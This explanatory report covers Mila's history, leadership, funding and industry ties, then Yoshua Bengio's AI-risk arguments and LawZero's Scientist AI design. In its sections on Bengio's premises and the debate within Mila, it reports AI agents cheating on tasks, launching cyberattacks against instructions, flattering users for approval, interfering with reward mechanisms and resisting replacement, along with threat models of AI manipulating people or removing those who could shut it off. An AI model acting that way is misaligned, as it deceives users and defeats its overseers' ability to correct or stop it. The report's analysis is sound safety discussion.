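# The leadership of Mila, Quebec's AI institute, from Yoshua Bengio onward

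## How Mila grew from one professor's laboratory and who runs it

Mila, the Quebec AI Institute, is a Montreal non-profit that brings together university researchers in machine learning, the field in which computer programs learn from data. It grew out of the laboratory of Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal. As of December 2026, its president and chief executive officer (CEO) is Valérie Pisano, who has held the post since 2018. Mila used that title for her in an October 2026 photograph caption. Bengio was scientific director until March 2025 and is now founder and scientific advisor. Hugo Larochelle has been scientific director since September 2025. Mila (2026) used both men's current titles in February. Pierre Boivin, vice-chair of the investment firm Claridge and chancellor of McGill University, chairs the eleven-member board, according to Mila's *Board of Directors*.

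Several terms recur in Mila's history. Deep learning, the basis of today's AI systems, is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. An AI agent takes actions to achieve a goal, whereas a predictor only answers questions. A misaligned AI system pursues aims that its makers or users did not intend. Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that AI causes harm on a very large scale because people misuse it or lose control of it.

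### From LISA to Mila

Bengio received his doctorate in computer science from McGill in 1991, did postdoctoral work at MIT and became a professor at the Université de Montréal in 1993. *Yoshua Bengio*, a profile by IVADO, another Montreal institute where he was scientific director, gives these dates. He started his laboratory in 1993 as the Laboratoire d'informatique des systèmes adaptatifs (LISA). It later became the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (MILA), a name Mila says it used only briefly. It has had its present name since 2017. Mila now asks people to capitalise only the first letter and never to say "the Mila".

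McGill had its own group, the Reasoning and Learning Lab, which dates from 2001. Its researchers, including Joëlle Pineau and Doina Precup, worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of them. The two specialities complement each other because a deep network can learn to recognise a situation, and reinforcement learning can teach a program what to do in it. In Mila's *Annual Report 2018–2019* (2020), Bengio wrote that bringing the groups together let them work on learning agents. He added that this "encourages us to think more carefully about the potential negative consequences" of some advances.

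The two groups formally joined in July 2017, when the Université de Montréal and McGill incorporated Mila as a non-profit, with the participation of Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school, and HEC Montréal, a business school. In early 2018 the four institutions pooled a team of 180 people, including nine professors and 140 students. Professors and students moved into a shared space of 90,000 square feet in the O Mile-Ex complex in January 2019.

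Bengio's standing had much to do with Mila's growth. In March 2019 the Association for Computing Machinery gave him, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for the breakthroughs that made deep neural networks an essential part of computing. The prize came too late to explain Mila's public money, which had first arrived two years earlier. In a tribute in Mila's annual report, Hinton wrote that Google Translate improved dramatically when Google replaced its phrase-based method with neural networks that used "attention", a technique that lets a network weigh which words of the original matter most for the word it is about to produce. He credited Bengio with a major role in that change. A fellow laureate's tribute in Mila's own report is not neutral evidence, but the example explains the interest of governments and companies, since university research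 had visibly improved a product that millions of people used. The laboratory had also built Theano, an early software library for machine learning that researchers elsewhere took up.

### Public money and growth

In March 2017 the federal government asked CIFAR, a national research organisation, to coordinate a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy and set up three centres: Mila, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii) in Edmonton and the Vector Institute in Toronto. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives the budget for the first phase (2017 to 2022) as C$125 million. In return, the three centres were to hire more scientists, do more research and train more students (Smith, 2017). *Quebec AI institute Mila opens giant new facility in Montreal* (Mann, 2019) put Mila's funding from CIFAR at C$44 million. The strategy also created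 research chairs for leading professors, and by the first annual report Mila's researchers held 20 of the 46.

Quebec's government set aside $100 million over five years for an AI cluster in its 2017–18 budget. In May 2017 Boivin agreed to co-chair a committee to advise the province on AI spending, with Guy Breton, rector of the Université de Montréal. The committee reported on 27 May 2018 and proposed up to $80 million for Mila over five years. The government's AI strategy confirmed the sum within a month, which Mila (2018) welcomed that July. By then Boivin was chairman of Mila's board, and Breton's university was one of its two main partners. The men who drew up the province's AI plan therefore had a stake in the institute at its centre, though some overlap between advisers and recipients is hard to avoid in a field this small.

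Both governments have kept funding Mila. Mila welcomed the $60 million for the three national institutes in the 2021 federal budget, and Mila (2022) welcomed the $217.2 million that Quebec promised to its AI sector as a whole between 2022 and 2027. In February 2026 Quebec announced another $36 million for Mila itself, which comes from the province's $7.5-billion innovation strategy, according to BetaKit's *Québec government invests $36 million to sustain Mila’s AI research*. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists a federal contribution to Mila for an AI computing cluster, running from 2025–26 to 2028–29. In June 2026 Ottawa published a new strategy, AI for All, with $2.3 billion in spending. *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) reports that Mila, Amii and Vector will share some of that money. The plan also pays for about 70 more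 research chairs.

Early on, Mila relied mostly on government grants, which made up $6.0 million of its $7.1 million in revenue in the year to March 2019, its accounts show. By 2024–25 revenue had grown about eightfold to $57.2 million, according to Mila's *2024-25 Impact Report*.

Headcounts are harder to compare, because Mila has counted different groups at different times. At the end of March 2019 it reported 306 researchers. The number of professors had grown from nine to 41 in a year, but only 15 of them were senior academic members; 18 were associates and eight came from industry. An undated version of Mila's home page lists more than 1,200 people and over 140 professors. In September 2025 Mila (2025) reported over 1,500 researchers, which is roughly consistent with a count from about the same time of 197 faculty members and 1,222 student researchers. The highest figure, "close to 2,000",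 comes from *Valérie Pisano*, Mila's official profile of her, as it stood in November 2026. That figure covers "researchers and professionals", so part of the rise since 2025 may come from counting a broader group.

### Who decides what

The posts of CEO and scientific director are separate, and both work with the board. As CEO, Pisano runs the organisation. Her first management team had vice-presidents for finance, partnerships and talent, and by July 2025 Mila's *Leadership Team* also included one for "Policy, Safety and Global Affairs". The scientific director chairs the Scientific Council and sets the direction of research. According to HEC Montréal's *Laurent Charlin appointed Mila’s interim scientific director* (2025), the director organises research with associate scientific co-directors, the council and the faculty, and also deals with the executive team and the board.

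A scientific director has limited power to order research at Mila. Its academic professors hold their posts at the universities, and Mila lists academic freedom among its values. A director who wants more work on a subject has to recruit people who care about it or persuade those already there.

Researchers have a say in who becomes scientific director. When Mila looked for a permanent successor to Bengio in 2025, its board and Scientific Council appointed the seven-member committee that chose Larochelle. In 2018, Mila still had an interim board when Boivin and Bengio announced Pisano's appointment as chief executive on 3 May. The interim board elected the new directors on 14 May, and Mila announced Bengio's own appointment as scientific director two days later (Mila, 2018).

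The board oversees strategy. In 2018 it had twelve members, six from universities and six from business. It had one committee for audit and another for governance and human resources. An official of Quebec's economy ministry attended as an observer, a status that normally carries no vote. A 2024 version of Mila's *Board of Directors* lists Pisano and Bengio as observers too.

Of the twelve, only Boivin and Frédéric Bouchard, a dean at the Université de Montréal, were still members in August 2026. The balance between academia and business had barely changed, with six of the eleven members holding university posts and the other five, including Boivin, coming from business. On 23 June, Mila (2026) announced the two newest members, Charles Brindamour, chief executive of Intact Financial, Canada's largest property and casualty insurer, and Alanna Watt, who heads McGill's Faculty of Science. Mila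 described both as prominent figures "from the business world", although Watt is a neuroscientist.

### Valérie Pisano

Pisano came from outside computer science. She has a master's degree in applied economics from HEC Montréal and worked as a consultant at McKinsey & Company. In 2014 she co-founded the Mobius Bias Project to start discussion of women's leadership in business. From 2016 she was chief talent officer at Cirque du Soleil, where, according to Mila (2018), she was responsible for the experience and engagement of 3,500 employees and artists. She started work at Mila on 21 May 2018.

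Her brief was growth. When she was appointed, Boivin said Mila "must drive the rise of artificial intelligence and economic development in Quebec". He said its mission went beyond academic work and would include technology transfer (getting research results into use at companies) and social dialogue. Bengio expected her to strengthen Mila both as a research organisation and as "a catalyst for the industry's development overall". Neither mentioned dangers from AI when welcoming her, and Bengio's public warnings came later.

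Her record against that brief is good. In her first year she recruited a management team, moved several hundred researchers from four universities into one building and signed up a group of corporate partners. Since then revenue has multiplied and the community has grown several times larger. It is harder to say how much of this is her doing, because the federal programme was already under way when she arrived, Quebec confirmed its large pledge a month after she started, and demand for people who understood deep learning was rising everywhere. Her own contribution is easiest to see outside the research itself, in the programmes for start-ups, the training courses and the staff who work on policy.

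The publications on her profile include an early venture into public policy, the COVI white paper, which described a mobile app for Covid-19 contact tracing in Canada. Users' phones would exchange information directly, and machine learning would combine many uncertain clues into a graded estimate of each person's risk of infection, to warn people early. The paper acknowledged that such an app could stigmatise people or expose their personal data, and set out a privacy strategy in response.

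Pisano has argued for years that responsible AI development and economic success go together. In 2022 she welcomed the second phase of the federal strategy as a chance to "once again confirm Canada's leadership". When Larochelle took over Mila's scientific leadership in September 2025, she called Canada's position "strategic" and Mila's role in it crucial. At the Quebec funding announcement of February 2026, she said that putting people and ethics first makes responsible AI "a unique competitive advantage, capable of driving our economy". On all three occasions she spoke as the head of an institute that depends on governments, at events where such an institute would be expected to sound confident. Her argument still has substance, but it could prove wrong. If careful development turned out to be slower or more expensive than careless development, a country that had treated responsibility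 as a selling point would have to choose between responsibility and economic success.

She has also endorsed a more commercial agenda. In the foreword to the 2024–25 report, she, Larochelle and Boivin promised to help researchers turn their findings into "new Canadian ventures" and to teach the public more about AI. In the autumn of 2026 she represented Mila in new partnerships with Inria, the French national institute for computer science, the German AI research centre DFKI, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. She sits on the Prime Minister's National Council on Artificial Intelligence and is a director of LawZero, the separate AI safety non-profit that Bengio launched in 2025, and of two companies, Chartwell and Énergir.

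### Ties to industry

Mila's founders wanted companies close by. The new premises had a dozen spaces for corporate tenants, and the first tenants were Hydro-Québec, the medical-imaging company Imagia, the consultancy QuantumBlack, Samsung and the City of Montreal. Mila had 19 formal industry partnerships in March 2019. The benefits it offered partners included better access to talent and "the opportunity to be associated with a prestigious AI brand".

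The companies brought in little money at first. In the year to March 2019, Mila received about $458,000 from research contracts and industry sponsorships, and spent just over $1 million on industry relationships and corporate laboratories. It spent $56,758 under the heading "AI for humanity". In effect, the public was paying to bring firms and researchers together, which was the policy. Boivin judged it a success, writing that the growth of Mila and of AI had helped attract some 30 companies to the Montreal area, with more than $700 million of investment.

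Mila's closer ties to companies were through its researchers. The first annual report listed five of the 15 senior academic professors with a company as well as a university: Pineau and Pascal Vincent with Facebook, Precup with DeepMind, Simon Lacoste-Julien with Samsung and Christopher Pal with Element AI. Larochelle, then at Google, was among the members from industry. About 30 per cent of the senior professors' papers that year had co-authors from companies, up from 14 per cent the year before.

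Bengio, Mila's scientific director, also co-founded Element AI and Imagia, which Mila described as leading companies in the city's AI sector. Imagia rented space at Mila, and another of its founders, Alexandre Le Bouthillier, sat on Mila's board. Michael Sabia was also on the board while he ran the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, the province's pension fund manager. In December 2018 the Caisse and Mila announced a joint space for young AI companies, and the first nine moved in the following spring.

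Lacoste-Julien, who led Samsung's laboratory at Mila, defended the arrangement by saying that all the work there was open science meant to benefit society. Publishing the work addresses the worry that a company might keep publicly supported research to itself. It does less to address concerns about which subjects are chosen. The laboratory studied speech recognition, machine translation and language understanding, all clearly useful to a phone maker.

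Mila's network has grown with the institute. In 2024–25, Mila had 176 partner organisations and counted 53 start-ups founded by its researchers. BetaKit reported that it has since launched a venture fund with the investment firm Inovia. One of the early start-ups, Lyrebird, whose founders were mentored by Bengio, made artificial voices that Mila called the most realistic in the world. The founders planned to release the technology gradually so that society could adapt and they could prevent harmful uses.

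## Bengio's turn from building AI to warning about it

In the spring of 2023, while he was still Mila's scientific director, Bengio began to warn publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe. He was 59 and had worked on neural networks since the 1980s. For most of that time he had thought such dangers too remote to affect his work.

### What he believed before ChatGPT

Bengio (2023) gave the fullest account of his earlier views in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, dated 12 August 2023. He recalled that for years he gave no thought to harmful uses of his research, because its results seemed so far from human abilities. When companies took up deep learning in the 2010s, he began to think about its social effects. He helped to start the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017–18, and led an international working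 group on responsible AI from 2020 to 2022. He wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and thought that with such adjustments AI would do more good than harm.

Sources from the time fit this account. In a subheading to its January 2016 interview with him, *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, MIT Technology Review, not Bengio, accused worried people of "misunderstanding the state of computer science". In an online discussion of his views that year, *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, one reader grouped him with Yann LeCun as a researcher who thought advanced AI was far off but approved of work on long-term safety. Bengio later described himself similarly, as glad that others studied safety and "quite content to continue on my course".

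Bengio read *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, before it came out. Russell argued, as Bengio later would, that AI more capable than people could threaten humanity if its aims differed from ours. Bengio wrote that he understood this intellectually but did not take in what it meant for his own career. He still expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries.

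### How he changed his mind

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. Its successor GPT-4 reasoned better, although OpenAI had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. Bengio had spent more than two years on a method for giving neural networks deliberate, step-by-step reasoning, which he considered the main ability they still lacked. If he or someone else succeeded, human-level AI could be close.

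In a June 2023 post, *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio cut his estimate of the time to superhuman AI from between 20 and 100 years to between five and 20. He gave the new range 95 per cent confidence in June but 90 per cent in August, so the figures are best read as an informed guess. In September 2025 he told the UN Security Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, according to the United Nations' *10005th Meeting (PM)*.

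By October 2026 he judged his earlier self more harshly. In an open letter in Transformer, a publication about AI, Bengio (2026) wrote that he played down colleagues' warnings and "fell into the trap of motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He now wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier.

Bengio changed his position in 2023 because of new evidence, after motivated reasoning had led him to set Russell's argument aside for more than three years. Outsiders can check the evidence, since ChatGPT surprised many people in the field, but they have to rely on his own account of the motivated reasoning. In 2023 he added that biases probably still affected his thinking. He also denied ever saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, a claim made in a BBC headline.

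### Letters and testimony

On 29 March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Mila announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* and then quoted his reasons in *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*.

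Those reasons were more modest than his later ones. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio worried mainly about how people would use AI, for example to manipulate voters or concentrate power in a few hands. He distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great weight to the far future. He wrote that long-term risks mattered but became less certain the further away they were, while harms to people alive today were "much more tangible". He said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

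Two months later he went further by signing a one-sentence statement published on 30 May by the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Obsolete, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were the lead signatories, followed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of other leading AI companies.

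On 25 July Bengio testified before a US Senate subcommittee as Mila's founder and scientific director. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) describes three routes to major harm: people could use AI as a weapon, a flawed system could fail in a critical role, or people could lose control of an AI that resists being turned off. Bengio named four things governments could influence: who has access to powerful systems, how well the systems' goals match human intentions, how capable they are, and how much they can do in the world. He asked for mandatory standards with independent audits, licences for companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and an international treaty backed by a UN agency like the one that monitors nuclear energy.

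Bengio wanted ethics committees in academic as well as industrial laboratories, and limits on who could obtain the code of the most capable models. He also suggested strict rules or bans on highly advanced AI that might develop goals of its own, and gave as an example reinforcement learning, the speciality McGill's researchers had brought to Mila. The limits would have applied only to very powerful systems, which few organisations can afford to train, so most of Mila's research would have continued.

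Valérie Pisano, Mila's chief executive, gave Bengio feedback on the testimony, and he thanked her again in the personal post of August 2023. Together with Mila's notices about the pause letter, this suggests that the institute's management helped its scientific director speak out, though commenting on a draft doesn't mean Pisano agreed with it.

### His argument in four premises

Bengio has refined his case since 2023, but its structure has changed little.

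1. AI capability is rising fast. The evidence about the past is strong. In July 2024 Bengio (2024), in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, pointed to more than two decades of test results in which AI models caught up with people in vision, speech and language. He granted that chatbots did not yet reason or plan as well as people, a gap that developers have since narrowed by training models to reason before they answer. His account of what comes next is extrapolation. He argued that an AI as good as the best AI researchers could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, and that together they might produce far more capable systems within months.

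2. Training can produce goals that nobody chose. Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post of 11 September 2026, explained how. A model first learns to imitate text by people who had goals of their own. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make behaviour that earns rewards more likely. If the reward depends on human approval, flattery can score better than the truth, and many users have met flattering chatbots. In 2026 AI agents from leading companies also cheated on tasks and launched cyberattacks against their instructions. These behaviours are evidence, but Bengio presents his explanation of them as a set of hypotheses.

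3. Agents with such goals may resist correction. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so an agent could come to protect itself even though nobody had asked it to. Bengio thinks this may explain how some models have behaved on learning that a newer version would replace them. Such cases make the premise plausible. That a future system would resist successfully is extrapolation, because nobody has dealt with a machine more capable than people across the board. In the 2023 FAQ he noted that software is easy to copy and that people who depended on an AI might defend it, both of which would make it harder to unplug.

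4. Competition discourages caution. This premise rests mostly on evidence about companies. Bengio cites the fossil-fuel industry and the drug thalidomide as cases where firms profited while others bore the harm. AI companies themselves say that a race forces them to move quickly. He accepts that they are racing but not that they have no choice.

Bengio compares instructing an AI to do no harm to writing a contract, which cannot cover every circumstance. Problems arise when developers give a system a main goal and a safety rule in ordinary language, and it is hard to satisfy both. A system that searches for the best way to reach the goal will then tend to find a reading of the rule that permits its plan, as a good legal team finds loopholes in a tax code. More capable systems search better, so on this account the problem grows with capability. Researchers have studied small examples, including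 systems that interfere with the mechanism that gives them rewards.

In the FAQ, Bengio also offered a way to put a number on the danger. He asked readers to estimate four probabilities:

- P_A: within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- P_B: if so, someone will deliberately give such an AI a catastrophic goal.
- P_C: if so, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
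- P_D: existing defences will then prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is roughly

P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B) × (1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

The bracketed term is the chance that at least one of the two dangerous events happens, if they are independent. Someone who put P_A at 50 per cent, P_B and P_C at 20 per cent each, and P_D at 90 per cent would get a risk of 1.8 per cent. Lowering P_D, the confidence in existing defences, to 50 per cent would raise the risk to 9 per cent. The formula makes disagreements easier to locate but cannot settle them, because every input is a judgement.

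Bengio gets from these premises to a policy by placing the burden of proof on those who say there is nothing to worry about. He thinks they should have very strong evidence when the stakes are this high. In the August 2023 post he recalled how the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed in 1939 about what it meant to be conservative. Fermi thought it meant playing down the 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Bengio thinks Fermi's approach is right for making scientific claims, but that decisions should follow Szilard's.

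### The International AI Safety Report

As chair of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio has had to present his own view alongside those of people who disagree with him. The project came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted in November 2023. It summarises the scientific evidence about advanced AI for governments, without recommending particular policies. Bengio wrote in July 2024 that it involved more than 70 experts and a panel from 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. Mila staff worked in its secretariat alongside officials of the UK's AI safety institute.

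An interim version of the report came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. The report covers a wider range of harms than Bengio's own warnings, including threats to privacy, copyright and human rights. The 2025 edition grouped them into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Its contributors disagreed about how likely people are to lose control of AI, so governments cannot treat the report as endorsing its chair's argument.

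At a public discussion on 20 February 2026, Bengio singled out the rapid rise of autonomous agents that can work for extended periods as a change since the 2025 edition, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). This matters to his argument because an agent may take many steps before anyone checks its work, whereas a chatbot user can read an answer before acting on it.

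### Disagreement inside Mila

Three Mila professors publicly opposed the extinction statement that their scientific director had signed. In 2023, Blake Richards of McGill, and Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar of the Université de Montréal, wrote *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* for Noema magazine with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google. They accepted that a superintelligent AI could conceivably cause human extinction, but thought it extremely unlikely. They argued that making this risk a global priority would draw attention away from present harms such as surveillance, disinformation and biased decisions.

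They first argued that species have driven others extinct by competing with them for resources, hunting them or changing their environment, and that AI was doing none of these. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and cables, they wrote, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the whole chain of production, from mines to chip factories. Getting there would take a long time, and people could step in at many "checkpoints" along the way.

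Bengio answered objections of this kind in his July 2024 post, without naming the essay. He argued that AI could speed up robotics research, and that a self-preserving system with robots to do its physical work would have an incentive to get rid of the people who might turn it off. He had already written in the FAQ that an AI without robots could pay or manipulate people to act for it. Richards and colleagues had considered manipulation, and proposed to counter it with public education and software similar to anti-phishing tools. Their checkpoints would protect people only if governments and companies stopped when they reached one, and competition gives both a reason to continue.

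The professors also compared the case for prioritising extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God, however unlikely his existence, because the penalty for disbelief is infinite. By that logic, they wrote, society should stop all AI research at once. Bengio replied that the probabilities were not tiny. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5 per cent. He conceded that such polls could not drive policy alone, but added that the argument also works with large finite losses. He is therefore not relying on Pascal's reasoning, though his reply does not establish that 5 per cent is right. Richards and colleagues gave no figure for the risk they called extremely unlikely.

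Neither side had much evidence on whether talk of extinction drew attention away from AI's present harms. Richards and colleagues pointed out that governments pass a limited number of laws, and that rules aimed at superintelligence could do damage. For instance, limits on the open release of models might reduce transparency and help monopolies. Bengio replied that nobody asks campaigners to keep quiet about climate change for the sake of exploited children. In June 2023 he had claimed that talk of extinction was speeding up regulation that would help with present harms, citing declarations by Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak. Declarations are weak evidence of regulation, but they count against the idea that the extinction debate had crowded it out. Bengio gave some ground on open release, writing that it was "painful" to ask whether freely shared knowledge is always good.

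The professors' position resembled Bengio's own that spring, when he wanted long-term risks weighed against their probability and called present harms more tangible. By 2024 he was arguing that even a low probability of catastrophe required attention. Others have continued to make the professors' point. Futurism's *Fear and Loathing* quotes a critic, Reisner, who noted that Bengio had warned of future political misuse of AI without mentioning the fake videos that already affect public debate.

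### What he asked for in 2026

Bengio no longer directed Mila's research when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he named three global threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He called for a shared system for reporting AI incidents and for requiring developers of the most advanced systems to hold licences and liability insurance.

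His demand for independent scrutiny had also grown stricter. In 2023 he had asked for mandatory standards with independent audits. Now he wanted developers to demonstrate to independent experts that a system was safe both to train and to deploy. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as his argument always has. He also holds that companies have no convincing way to control their most powerful systems, so the rule, if strictly applied, would halt work on such systems until somebody found one.

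*Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also asked for international safeguards at the meeting. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that the council could not ignore them. The United States disagreed, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI development or to create new global governance.

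Bengio does not expect governments to regulate in time. In the October letter he therefore appealed to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", and urged those who put safety first to leave the companies building the most advanced AI. He argued that safety teams there were not slowing the race enough, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with releasing the next model. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently left Anthropic and described an "atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who thought the race would go on whatever they did. He also rejected the argument that American companies must reach the most powerful AI before China does, because in his view neither country is ready to build it safely.

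The usual objection to such calls is that the people most worried about safety would be the ones to leave, and colleagues with fewer doubts would then make the decisions. Bengio conceded part of this, writing that there were "real reasons to continue", above all that employees have far more information and resources than the public. The choice depends on how much a worried employee can change from inside, which surely varies with the job. Someone who can delay an unsafe release gives up more influence by leaving than someone whose findings managers ignore. Bengio also has an interest in the outcome, because he hopes to recruit some of those who leave. He told employees that LawZero and similar groups lacked "time, and people like you".

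## Bengio's move to LawZero

On 28 March 2025, Bengio stepped down as Mila's scientific director and took the new post of founder and scientific advisor. In Mila's statement that day (Mila, 2025), he said his safety research needed a great deal of time, which was "difficult to reconcile with the administrative obligations" of the job. He had been warning of catastrophe from AI for two years and had also been trying to build something to prevent it. He began that work, which led to LawZero, in the spring of 2024, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*.

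Bengio remained a core academic member of Mila with a federally funded research chair, and he still supervised dozens of master's and doctoral students at the Université de Montréal. He also kept his seat on Mila's Scientific Council, which his successor chairs.

Bengio left the same post at IVADO that week. He became a special advisor there on 25 March, again to free time for safety research and international policy, according to IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025). He stayed on its scientific committee and continued to co-lead its research group on AI safety and alignment.

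### A separate organisation with roots at Mila

Bengio launched LawZero on 3 June 2025 as a non-profit, legally separate from Mila, to build AI that is safe by design. In *Introducing LawZero*, he asked whether it was still wise to model AI on human intelligence, with its biases and capacity for deception, as machines approached human ability. A separate organisation suits a project with one goal because LawZero can hire people to build a particular system and does not have to persuade professors to work on it.

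Mila incubated the project, and its researchers did much of the early work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, February 2025) set out the plan for LawZero's system, Scientist AI, and 12 of the paper's 13 authors listed Mila as an affiliation. LawZero published its safety case in July 2026, and ten of that paper's 16 authors listed LawZero, while only three listed Mila.

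Some of LawZero's managers also came from Mila. Justine Gauthier, its general counsel, had been responsible for Mila's legal affairs and corporate governance (LawZero, *Justine Gauthier*). Catherine Saine, who runs development and operations, had been in charge of strategic initiatives for Mila's chief executive (LawZero, *Catherine Saine*).

Bengio is LawZero's co-president and scientific director. According to LawZero's announcement, the other co-president, Sam Ramadori, is executive director and previously ran BrainBox AI, a start-up that uses AI to make buildings more efficient. The division of work resembles Mila's and should spare Bengio some of the administration he gave as his reason for leaving.

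Pisano, Mila's chief executive, helps oversee LawZero but does not manage it. She is one of six directors named in LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026). The others are Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose and the chair, Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The directors' priorities for the year included raising money, securing computing power and expanding abroad. Ardern joined Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, on an unpaid advisory council.

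Two of the six directors therefore hold posts at Mila. That makes it easier for the organisations to work together, but they could also compete for researchers, computing power and federal money, in which case Pisano would have duties to both. Outsiders sometimes confuse the two organisations. In November 2026, for example, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said that Mila was building LawZero's system.

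### From philanthropy to public money

LawZero started with about US$30 million from philanthropic donors. Be Giant reported $40 million, which is roughly the same amount in Canadian dollars. A grant from the Gates Foundation took the total above US$35 million. The Canadian government followed with a letter of intent in February 2026. On 16 September, Canada and Germany announced up to C$300 million at ALL IN, an AI conference in Montreal.

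LawZero (2026) described this funding as "a commitment of up to $300M", so the total could be lower. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), however, reported that LawZero had "secured" the full $300 million. That amount would be more than five times Mila's revenue for 2024–25.

LawZero plans to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C. It needs a lot of computing power because it intends to train its own model from scratch. The Canadian government also wants AI capacity in Canada. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said the investment would help ensure that companies and researchers build the next generation of AI "safely, responsibly, and on Canadian terms".

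LawZero was founded as a non-profit partly to protect it from market and government pressure, but with the new funding, two governments may supply most of its budget. Either government could push for work that suits its own industry. Having two public funders as well as private donors reduces that risk, because no single backer could close LawZero by withdrawing.

### How Scientist AI would work

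In the February 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues proposed an AI designed to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system could help scientists form hypotheses, check the actions of AI agents before they carry them out, and assist research into safer superhuman AI.

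At its centre is the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. It does not settle on one explanation of the data. It aims at what statisticians call a Bayesian posterior, which starts with a weight for each possible explanation and raises the weights of those that account for the data well:

new weight ∝ old weight × probability of the data if the explanation is true

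To estimate the risk of an action, it then averages over the explanations:

probability of harm = sum of (weight × probability of harm if the explanation is true)

Suppose an AI agent proposes installing a software patch on a hospital's computers, and the hospital allows at most a 1 per cent risk of serious harm. The Predictor evaluates three explanations of what the patch is.

| Explanation | Weight | Probability of harm if true | Contribution to the risk |
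|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is routine | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| The patch contains a mistake | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0050 |
| An attacker has altered the patch | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.0300 |
| All three | 1.00 | | 0.0357 |

The risk is about 3.6 per cent, so the system blocks the patch. A system that relied only on the most likely explanation would estimate the risk at 0.1 per cent and install the patch. Most of the risk comes from an explanation that is probably false, which is why Bengio wants the AI to keep considering unlikely explanations.

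In about 96 of 100 such cases, this caution would block a patch that would have done no harm. The hospital could get the patch approved by gathering evidence, for instance by checking with the supplier that nobody had tampered with it. Approval would require the weight of the third explanation to fall below about 0.7 per cent, if the first two kept their relative weights.

LawZero's own rule is relative. It compares the odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds it:

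Δ = logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p))

H is a harmful event specified by the designers, and Q is the Predictor's estimate. If Δ reaches a chosen threshold, the system returns "noprediction" instead of an answer. Because Δ is based on odds, a threshold set at a doubling of the odds would block a rise in risk from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent, but would permit a much larger absolute rise, from 10 to 18 per cent, when the background risk is already high.

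LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent, but also estimates a 30 per cent chance that giving this answer would lead to harm, so the system withholds it.

### Training without goals

LawZero hopes that two training choices will keep the Predictor free of goals. The first is to separate facts from claims in the training data, because a model that imitates people's writing may pick up their drives. Direct measurements, the results of computer programs and proven statements would count as facts. Almost everything else would enter the data as a record that somebody claimed it, with the source and date.

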